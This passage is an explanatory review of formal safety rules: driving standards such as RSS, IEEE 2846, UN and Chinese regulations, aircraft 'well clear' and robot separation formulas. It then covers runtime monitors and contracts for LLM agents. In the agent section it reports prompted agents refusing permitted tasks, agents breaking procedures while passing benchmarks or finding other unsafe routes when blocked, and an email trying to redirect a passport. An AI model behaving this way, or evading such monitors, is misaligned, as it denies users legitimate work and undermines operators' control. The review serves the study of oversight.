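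The regulation partly addresses this. Its annex says that automated systems may prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards, and its general requirements say that the system must avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. This duty resembles the fifth principle of RSS and, taken literally, goes well beyond the human bar. But the annex gives a method for testing only whether a system meets the human bar. Regulators could test the stronger duty by giving the model driver a machine's reaction time, but the bar would then no longer describe a human and would rise whenever sensors improved.

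The narrow range of situations is harder to fix. Both of the regulation's models respond only by braking, and both apply only to roads without pedestrians, cyclists or crossing traffic. A person at a city junction may steer, wait, edge forward or make eye contact with another driver. A good model of braking for a cut-in is almost no help in predicting whether that person would notice a cyclist behind a bus.

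Researchers are trying to widen the range of situations that driver models cover. CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours* describes i4Driving, an EU project that is building a collection of human driving models as a baseline for automated cars. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) proposes a single model of how people avoid collisions. Waymo's attentive driver already covers conflicts on city streets. Each extension needs evidence from real emergencies, which is scarce. Olleja and colleagues had only 38 usable events for motorway cut-ins, which are among the simplest conflicts to model, but these were enough to show that neither of the regulation's driver models behaved like the person it was supposed to represent.

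## How far standards bodies and regulators have adopted formal rules

Mobileye and its parent company Intel hoped that RSS would become an industry standard and a test that regulators could use. Weast's slides, *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, present it to regulators as an objective benchmark that does not depend on any particular technology. Standards bodies took up the subject, but their rules for driving in general contain hardly any formulas. Formulas much like the RSS safe distance do appear in standards for uncrewed aircraft and industrial robots.

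### From RSS to a list of assumptions

In December 2019 Intel announced that IEEE would develop a formal mathematical model of safe decision-making for automated vehicles. Jack Weast of Intel led project 2846, and Intel contributed RSS as a starting point. The standard, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022), lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer has to consider in each of a set of scenarios, but it does not prescribe a formal model of safe decision-making.

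The safe-distance formula shows how much the standard leaves open. Apart from the two speeds, the only value in the formula that describes another vehicle's behaviour is the front car's maximum braking. The standard requires developers to consider how hard the car ahead might brake, but it doesn't set a figure for that braking or a gap to keep. In assume-guarantee terms, it specifies which topics the assumption must cover and leaves the guarantee to each company.

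According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, the standard does include methods to help a reviewer verify whether a model takes the minimum set of assumptions into account. This check would catch a developer who forgot that the car ahead can brake, but not one who assumed it would brake gently and let the car behind follow too closely.

The same page says that industry and government need a standard that is "open, transparent and technology neutral". A list of assumptions suits this aim because competing models can all use it, and a companion paper applies it to several. Commercial rivalry probably mattered too, since a standard built on the RSS formula would have made Mobileye's competitors adopt Mobileye's design. Nvidia published its own model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019, and Mobileye publicly accused Nvidia of copying RSS.

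Choosing values also remained difficult. In a slide presentation, Weast lists the maximum braking of six vehicles, from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, and asks what a car should assume about the vehicle ahead. In the earlier example at 25 m/s, assuming the Porsche's braking instead of the Civic's adds 13 metres to the safe distance.

In April 2025, IEEE published recommended practice 3321, which explains how to apply the 2022 standard (IEEE, 2025). A developer identifies the relevant scenarios and road users, then decides which assumptions apply and updates them as the scene changes. To choose values, the developer runs the safety model with candidate figures and compares the results with performance goals. Intel's engineers chose their sideways limits in much the same way. Two companies with different goals can follow the practice and end up with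 different values.

An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) lists its publication date as May 2026, when the approved draft was on sale and the formal version was due that summer.

None of these documents guarantees that a car is safe, as IEEE states in their scope sections. The 2022 standard and its amendment also do not cover errors in perception and prediction.

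Eight companies had votes in the working group in May 2026: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye and Intel did not have votes, though the group also had four non-voting companies that its report does not name. Waymo's Francesca Favaro was interim chair. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attend occasionally as observers, so companies that have to make assumptions about other road users vote on which assumptions to consider.

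### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

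The duties concerning behaviour are short. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to anything relevant to its driving, and try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists the changes made to the draft of Regulation No. 185 before the vote. Most corrected wording and numbering, though some revised the provisions on fallback and data recording.

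Formal accounts of fault can disagree when two cars share in causing a collision, which makes a duty not to cause one difficult to check. The UN drafters did not choose among these accounts. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a collection of the working documents, includes a proposal by the engineering society SAE to explain the duty. Under this proposal, if a car collides during testing, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and, if the system played a part, show what it has changed. For collisions after the car goes on sale, the proposal refers to the law of the country where the crash happened.

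The regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. British officials proposed guidance saying that other drivers may still have to adjust their speed, for example when an automated car joins from a slip road. The UN relies on the word "unreasonable" to address a concern that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues addressed with an inequality.

The overall standard is again a competent and careful human driver. UNECE considered a proposal for the accompanying guidance under which a manufacturer could apply this standard by comparing the system either with a reference driver, as in the motorway models of UN Regulation No. 157, or with a set of behaviours expected of good drivers.

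To show that a system meets the requirement, the manufacturer submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For rear-end collisions, the manufacturer might claim that the car never hits a vehicle ahead that brakes within stated limits. RSS could supply the argument, with braking tests and driving logs as the evidence. Another manufacturer could argue from simulated crashes or a model driver instead, so the authority would have to judge two different arguments about the same driving situation.

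Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of the cars in service. Tests still take place in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, but they serve as evidence for the manufacturer's safety case.

This approach can cover situations that nobody thought to write a test for, but it also makes parts of the regulation hard to check. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifying requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment.

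Regulators may return to numerical measures when monitoring fleets. The European Commission tested possible safety indicators on a US collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832. The high score for distance is partly to be expected, since the gap closes before every rear-end crash. The Commission presents these measures as tools for monitoring fleets and supporting safety cases, so a short gap would be a warning sign rather than a breach.

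The two texts have different legal status. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The GTR does not bind manufacturers by itself. Each country is expected to start incorporating it into its own rules or give notice that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into federal regulations. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a general duty not to cause collisions does not meet that requirement.

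Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice to the parties, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would apply in about a month.

### Britain's principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The transport secretary must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The draft in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard as that of a careful and competent human driver. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), there are ten proposed principles, covering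 matters such as vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules and other road users.

The government based the principles on behaviour because members of the public found it easier to describe. In workshops, they readily said what a careful driver does but rarely described careful driving in terms of statistics or outcomes. Officials also expect to be able to test behaviour before a car goes on the road.

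The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, had earlier considered a standard closer to RSS. It would have required an automated car to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Like RSS, it would have made fault central, but somebody would have had to define fault.

Some respondents wanted a higher standard than a careful and competent driver. The government rejected this partly because industry respondents said such a standard was undefined and could not be measured. But the government also reports that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, so the same objection applies to the standard it chose. ITS UK, an industry association that supports the draft, asks for clear definitions and objective metrics in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

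The Dutch vehicle authority is trying a more concrete definition of the careful and competent driver for automated lane keeping. It defines this driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. These are real people whose driving can be observed, but an examiner still has to decide whether the car drives as well as they do.

The British statement remains a draft. Consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version will guide the minister's decisions but will not set a pass-or-fail test for cars. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the government saw no need for a separate principle on explainability. Investigators will have to look to other parts of the British framework to learn why a car acted as it did.

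### China's rules

China had a standard based on RSS before IEEE finished its own. Around 2020, the China ITS Industry Alliance, a transport technology association, adopted RSS as the framework for a standard on safe decision-making by automated vehicles. It was a voluntary group standard, and China's later national rules were based on a different approach.

The voluntary national standard *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024) requires an automated car to obey traffic rules and to meet the "reasonable expectations of other road users". Its mandatory successor, GB 44721-2026, applies to systems that drive by themselves under defined conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes the benchmark as a qualified and attentive human driver performing the same task.

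Complying with China's automated driving standard involves more outside testing than its wording suggests. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, written for European companies, describes three layers of checks: assessors review the company's ability to manage safety, they audit its safety dossier, and a third party then runs confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The standard sets requirements for particular scenarios, and SESEC considers it more detailed than the UN text. China published the standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

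A separate Chinese proposal comes closer to a checkable standard of conduct. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, describes a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law under which an automated car would have to pass a traffic-rule compliance test before its maker could produce or import it. In September 2026, officials published a draft mandatory standard for the content and methods of such a test. To make the test repeatable, its designers will have to decide what counts as a breach of each traffic rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues did when they gave a car three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in.

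Chinese authorities do set exact figures for things that are easier to count. Shanghai's rules for road trials require the operator to send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per vehicle at first and, with approval, allow each officer to oversee up to three. An inspector can check compliance with both rules from a log, but neither rule covers how the car drives.

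### "Well clear" in the air

For decades, US flight rules have required pilots to see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, without specifying a distance. A pilot can judge this by eye. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, so engineers needed a definition of "well clear" that a computer could apply to sensor data.

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published one in 2017 in DO-365, its standard for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. It depends partly on a quantity called modified tau. Let r be the horizontal distance between two aircraft, c the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D a fixed distance of 4,000 feet (1.2 km). If r is greater than D, then

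$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}.$$

If r is D or less, modified tau is zero. Two aircraft have lost well clear when all three of these conditions hold:

$$0 \le \tau_{\text{mod}} \le 35\ \text{s}, \qquad m \le 4000\ \text{ft}, \qquad |h| \le 450\ \text{ft}.$$

Here m is the horizontal distance at which the two aircraft would pass each other if both kept their present course and speed, and h is their difference in height.

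If two aircraft at the same height fly straight at each other, each at 200 knots, they stop being well clear when they are 7.4 km apart. If one instead approaches the other from behind, flying 50 knots faster, they stop being well clear at 1.75 km. A plain limit of 35 seconds to collision would let the faster aircraft get as close as 900 metres, which the D² term in the formula prevents.

Researchers chose the values by simulating large numbers of encounters, but the values also had to fit existing traffic. The researchers first recommended a vertical limit of 700 feet. The committee lowered it to 450 feet because aircraft routinely and legally pass 500 feet above or below each other, and the system would have treated those passes as violations.

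Later definitions use other values for different encounters:

| Encounter | Time limit | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft transmits its position, away from airports | 35 s | 4,000 ft | 450 ft |
| Other aircraft does not transmit its position | None | 2,200 ft | 450 ft |
| Close to an airport | None | 1,500 ft | 450 ft |
| Small drone, under the separate standard ASTM F3442 | None | 2,000 ft | 250 ft |

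NASA wrote DAIDALUS, the reference algorithm that RTCA includes in DO-365. It uses the positions and velocities of the aircraft to predict whether they will stay well clear of each other, and works out which headings, speeds and climb rates would bring them too close. The remote pilot sees these as bands to avoid. César Muñoz, Anthony Narkawicz and colleagues at NASA proved the core algorithms correct in PVS, a proof assistant. They also showed that the definition of well clear is symmetric, so two aircraft with the same data agree on whether they are well clear.

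This proof covers less than the RSS theorem. It shows that the algorithm correctly calculates losses of well clear if the other aircraft flies straight on, but not that the aircraft never collide, because the other pilot may turn. A guarantee that assumes steady motion is too weak for cars, but aircraft need more time to change course, and the large distances between them leave time to recalculate when one does.

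RTCA has revised DO-365 several times, and one revision, DO-365C, came out in 2022. The US Federal Aviation Administration refers to DO-365 in TSO-C211, its approval standard for this equipment, but DO-365 is not itself law. Pilots on board an aircraft still have to judge "well clear" by eye.

### Robots beside people

Factory standards use a formula that looks much more like RSS. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure the distance between a robot and a person, and the robot must stop before the person can reach it. For constant speeds, the minimum distance in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) is

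$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h during the time T_r that the system takes to react and the time T_s that the robot takes to stop. The robot moves at v_r during T_r and then travels a braking distance B. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the protected area before the sensors detect it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

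With illustrative values, take a robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3:

| Part of the calculation | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| Person walking at 1.6 m/s for 0.4 seconds | 0.64 |
| Robot before it starts to brake | 0.10 |
| Robot while braking | 0.15 |
| Reach and measurement errors | 0.25 |
| Minimum distance | 1.14 |

The standard figure of 1.6 m/s is used when the system does not measure the person's speed. Like the 8 m/s² in RSS, it is an assumption, and a person can exceed it. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the same time and could reach the robot before it stopped.

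The formula does not rely on the person to do anything, whereas the RSS following distance relies on the front car not stopping instantly. The formula also accounts for sensor error, which the RSS formula and IEEE 2846 leave out. Both differences make the distance longer, but in a factory this usually causes only a short pause in the work.

The calculation grew out of an older rule for how far from a machine to place light curtains and other guards. That distance is a person's approach speed multiplied by the machine's stopping time, plus an allowance. The rule is now in ISO 13855, revised in 2024. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main safety standard for robot installations, incorporated the requirements for robots that share a space with people. ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use them to show that a machine meets legal safety requirements.

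### Why most driving rules have no formula

The most obvious reason is the variety of situations. A robot that stops for an approaching person needs one calculation, and two aircraft in open sky need little more. A car has to follow, merge, turn, give way and pass parked vans, and RSS needs a different definition of safe distance for several of these. The European Union faced this variety when it wrote rules for fully automated vehicles. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) supplements tests with documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are so complex.

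Even agreeing on whom a rule protects can be difficult. When the UN group was finishing its texts, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers only roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, includes a formula for cut-ins. Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving in general, relies on safety cases and has no formula. The same forum adopted both, so it was willing to use a formula when the range of situations was narrow. The wider range of situations in general driving explains why a formula cannot be the whole standard, but not why No. 185 has none. Cars follow other cars on nearly every road, so the drafters could have set a minimum following distance and used safety cases for the rest.

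Differences in control over the other agents help explain the rest. A factory owner can train the workers, mark the floor and put up a fence if people keep walking into the robot's area. Pilots hold licences, many aircraft transmit their positions, and controllers manage much of the busy airspace. Nobody has comparable control over the drivers around an automated car. They may move into any gap it leaves, and a longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry, so the figures in a driving formula affect people who never agreed to them.

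Commercial interests favored the same outcome. The robot formula developed from general rules for machine guards, and NASA, a public agency, released DAIDALUS as open-source software. RSS, by contrast, came from a company that sells driving systems, even though Intel published its RSS software openly. Safety cases let each company keep its own design. In June 2026 the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers welcomed the UN texts partly for their "flexibility for innovation". Governments also had reason to want flexibility, because the same requirements had to work under very different approval systems. The evidence for commercial motives is circumstantial, since companies that sincerely doubted RSS would have supported the same outcome.

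Liability makes driving formulas harder to accept. The aircraft and robot formulas determine only whether two parties are too close, while RSS also determines who is to blame for a crash. A regulator that adopted all of RSS would therefore be deciding that a driver who brakes too hard to save a child is at fault for being hit from behind. Manufacturers would also have reason to worry that a court would treat any breach of the formula as proof of negligence.

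Governments have so far left that decision to existing law. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that courts should decide compensation for automated-driving crashes under the ordinary civil and traffic codes. Courts may order companies to hand over complete driving records when needed to establish the cause of a crash.

A regulator could separate the two parts of RSS by requiring a following distance, which inspectors could measure, and leaving fault to the courts. The UN group could consider this approach in a second phase of work on both texts. China, the European Union, the United States and four other parties proposed that phase in November 2026, with final drafts due by January 2029.

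## Writing checkable rules for software agents

A software agent built on a language model acts by calling tools. It writes a structured request, such as one to refund $30 on a particular order, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns a result. A checker for such an agent works on these calls and results instead of the positions and speeds used to check a car. The other parties are the services that answer the calls, the users who give instructions, and other programs, some of which may be agents.

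Rules for software agents are in some ways easier to check than rules for self-driving cars. A log can record a call exactly, while a car has to estimate how far away a cyclist is. A program between the agent and its tools can also check each call before letting it through, since a refund, unlike braking, can wait a second. But a car can only steer, accelerate and brake, while a tool may send an email, delete a database or run a script the agent has just written. No single formula like the safe distance covers all of these actions, so the rules have to come from the policies of whoever deploys the agent.

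### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a shop tells its customer-service agent to issue refunds only after approval and never above $42. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a similar rule to introduce ContrAgent, a program that checks tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts.

The rule's author first needs predicates that a program can evaluate at each step. "Refund" is true when the agent calls the refund tool, "amount" is a number in that call, and "approval" is true when the record shows an approval. The rule then becomes

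$$(\lnot\,\text{refund}\;\;U\;\;\text{approval})\;\land\;G(\text{refund}\Rightarrow\text{amount}\le 42).$$

G means "at every step", as in the motorway rules. The expression *p U q* means that *q* eventually happens and *p* holds until then.

Software can turn any formula of this kind into an automaton that reads the calls one at a time. This one needs only three states: no approval yet, approved, and broken. Here is how a session might go:

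| The agent's next step | What the monitor finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing in the rule applies | Runs |
| Refund $30 | No approval yet | Blocked |
| Request approval, and receive it | Refunds are now possible | Runs |
| Refund $50 | The amount is above $42 | Blocked |
| Refund $40 | Approved and within the limit | Runs |
| Refund another $40 | Approved and within the limit | Runs |

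ContrAgent removes a blocked call from the record it monitors, so the agent can carry on. It also sends the agent a short explanation, such as an instruction to check the policy first.

The customer in this session receives $80 on one approval, because the formula limits each refund separately and accepts any earlier approval. If the shop meant $42 in total, the formula needs a running total, which ContrAgent can keep. If each approval covers only one order, the formula has to compare order numbers. The original sentence is unclear on both points, and a human employee would probably have asked about them.

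In another respect, the formula is stricter than the sentence. *U* requires an approval to happen eventually, so a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours counts as a breach. The fix is to add "or no refund ever happens", as Xiao and colleagues do in a similar rule about checking the policy before a refund.

### Failed assumptions and broken guarantees

The $42 rule assumes nothing about the agent's surroundings. Suppose that the shop replaces the fixed limit with one from a policy service. The contract can then assume that the service supplies valid authorisations, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised amount. ContrAgent monitors the two halves separately and gives one of three verdicts:

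| State of the record | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The assumption has failed, and no later event can repair it | Idle (the agent is excused) |
| The guarantee has failed beyond repair, but the assumption has not | Fail (the agent broke the contract) |
| Anything else | Active |

An operator can therefore tell a faulty service from a faulty agent. During a live session, ContrAgent intervenes in both cases, so a failed assumption does not leave the agent unconstrained. It can withhold an invalid authorisation so that the agent does not act on it, but it cannot undo anything the service has already done.

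A review of a finished record does not offer this protection. If the assumption covers the whole session, its failure at any point excuses the agent, even for what it did earlier. An agent that overpaid a customer in the first minute would receive the verdict "idle" if the policy service sent a faulty authorisation in the last minute.

Duties with no deadline, such as sending a confirmation after every refund, are easier to handle for software agents than for vehicles on the road, because an agent's session ends. ContrAgent treats the duty as pending until then, reminds the agent of it, and records a failure if the agent has not sent the confirmation by the end of the session.

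### How well ContrAgent works

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 40 tasks per domain.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
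|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rise in safety from 32 to 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the unguarded agent had not been told the rules. Putting the procedure in the prompt raised safety to 94 per cent. ContrAgent's main advantage over the prompt is in completed tasks, since the prompted agent refused many requests it should have accepted. With ten or more constraints in the procedure, the prompted agent completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77 per cent at every level of complexity. On a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98.

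SOPBench is a favourable setting because its procedures already come as structured constraints, but the rules were still incomplete. The researchers replayed 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from many models, and the same library of contracts caught about 75 per cent of them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, it caught 55 per cent of 95 unsafe runs. The researchers attribute nearly all the misses to situations that no rule covered.

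A second experiment looked at runs that τ²-bench had scored as successful. This benchmark scores a customer-service agent by the final state of the database, so an agent can pass while ignoring the procedure. Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents and applied them to 4,464 recorded runs. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt.

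Most of that gap comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in at least 97 per cent of its successful runs. Without that rule, its rates of reliable and compliant success in the three domains rise from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent. Other breaches matter more, such as when o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage, which it did in 46 per cent of its successful runs in the telecoms domain. A count of breaches is therefore a poor measure of conduct unless somebody also ranks the rules by importance, as Censi and colleagues do for cars.

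### Calls that carry their own proof

A monitor like ContrAgent has to reach every verdict by itself, so its rules must be simple enough for a program to check immediately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply, with each tool call, a mathematical proof that the agreed clauses will hold throughout the call. Such a proof can be difficult to find but is routine to check. A program called the Airlock checks it and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

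In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments, including fees, stay within €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee. It pays the fee to the agency once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

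The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating from the *expert*, a language model with a fixed prompt that both sides chose when they signed. The hotel gets a 5, and repeating the request returns the same recorded rating. The agent then requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock rejects both calls because the statement the agent would have to prove is false in each case, without detecting the agency's conflict of interest or that the email is fraudulent.

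For a given call, let D(s, s′) mean that the tool's model allows the state s′ to occur during the call if it starts in state s. C(s) means that the clauses hold in s, and v is what the agent can see. Leaving aside the delay between looking and acting, the agent must prove that

$$\forall s:\;\big(\text{View}(s)=v \land C(s)\big)\Rightarrow\Big(\exists s'\,D(s,s')\;\land\;\forall s'\,\big(D(s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\big)\Big).$$

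In words, for every compliant state that fits what the agent sees, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the clauses. After the Aurora booking, the agent can prove this for a well-rated hotel with charges capped at €1,100. It cannot prove it for a cap of €1,101, because one allowed outcome is a total of €2,001. Without the requirement of at least one outcome, a call that the tool's model did not cover would pass, because there would be no outcomes to violate the clauses.

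The first main theorem is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, like the one for RSS. The contract starts in a compliant state, each accepted call passes only through compliant states, and so does the control step that the Airlock runs between calls. The theorem applies to the recorded state and needs four assumptions, A1 to A4 in the table. Two more assumptions extend it to the real world. A seventh assumption, isolation, lets the parties justify the assumptions about tools once and reuse them for any agent, including a malicious one.

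| Assumption | In the travel example | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| A1: sound checking | The checker accepts no false proof | Developers of the proof checker |
| A2: coverage | The booking tool's model includes every charge that can appear in the record | Tool developer and booking service |
| A3: start and control | The contract starts with the fee in place, and control steps keep the clauses | Whoever designs the contract, with a proof checked at the start |
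| A4: execution integrity | The call that runs is the one whose proof passed | Airlock provider, whose running software both sides can verify |
| A5: fidelity | A recorded booking matches a confirmation that the hotel really issued | Tool developer, booking service and hotel |
| A6: adequacy | The clauses rule out what the family wants to avoid | Family and agency |
| A7: isolation | The agent has no way to send the passport except through the tool | Airlock provider |

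The last column shows one reasonable division. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the actual division to the parties, who would record before signing which assumptions remain, what evidence supports each, who accepts responsibility for it and what happens if it fails. This is clearer than the arrangement on the road, where drivers rely on strangers to brake without any agreement between them. However, agreeing to pay for a failure does not make it less likely, and some conditions depend on companies that may refuse to sign.

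The theorem does not guarantee the family a trip. An agent that finds no proofs does nothing, and the deadline then triggers the refund. The clauses may also be wrong. If the contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, the agent can book a useless holiday with a valid proof for every booking. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, but they have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or how much the arrangement costs. Their theory also covers only one agent under one contract.

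### Order, data and side effects

Three other systems check sequences of actions, and they differ mainly in which facts their rules can use.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has rules about what must come before or after a tool call. It can also query the tools' databases. One rule allows the agent to open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The history of calls may not reveal who owns an order, so a monitor that reads only the history cannot enforce the ownership rule. ContrAgent's τ²-bench rules leave out requirements of this kind. Agent-C checks a call while the language model is still writing it, and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule.

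*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks particular items through a run. It enforces the written instructions of *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents. In one example, an agent processes dashcam video to find moving objects. It estimates the camera's own motion, then uses that estimate to produce the final result without the required validation. The agent does validate the final file, so the run would satisfy a rule that required only "a validation". VIGIL's rule requires the agent to validate the same estimate that the next step uses.

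*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) checks a command's effects on the computer rather than its text. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, watches the command's requests to the operating system, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It also labels data, and the labels follow the data when it is copied. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the file now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label. If Tether cannot determine whether data moved from one file to another, it assumes the data moved. The policy is written in Lean, so its writers can also prove general properties of it, such as that an agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file.

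| | Agent-C | VIGIL | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules can refer to | Order of calls, their contents, tool databases | Order of calls, the same item across calls | Files, network access, privileges, flows of data |
| Test | Retail and airline customer service | 152 labelled runs of office, operational and engineering tasks | Two benchmarks of coding agents |
| Breaches stopped or detected | All | 69 of 72 | All that it could model |
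| Cost to legitimate work | Success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | False alarms on 8 of 80 runs | False alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of runs |

These results are not comparable, because each team defined a breach differently. Agent-C's perfect score measures compliance with the rules it enforces, so it follows almost directly from the design. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, since it suggests that a rejected call can lead an agent to make a better one. Tether's perfect score excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow and attacks that depend on things Tether does not trace, such as databases and background programs. VIGIL had the hardest test, because people had labelled the runs independently of its verdicts. A language model judging the same runs caught only 48 of the 72 breaches, though it raised slightly fewer false alarms than VIGIL.

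Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs of published skills. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34. Several of the confirmed alerts came from defects in the instructions. For example, one NVIDIA workflow set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster.

Blocking unsafe actions does not always lead to good results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules and monitors for agents. In one, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. ContrAgent's 90 per cent on SOPBench shows that this outcome is avoidable, at least where the permitted route is clear and the monitor tells the agent what to do next. The review gives seven of the field's nine main findings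 its lowest certainty rating, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

### What the record leaves out

A monitor can enforce "no refund before approval" only if the record shows approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that the field's standard test data mostly lacks them. They wrote five general rules in a logic that can express time limits and refer to particular objects. Like the refund rule, each requires approval before a risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or a data export. They then replayed recorded runs through an existing monitor.

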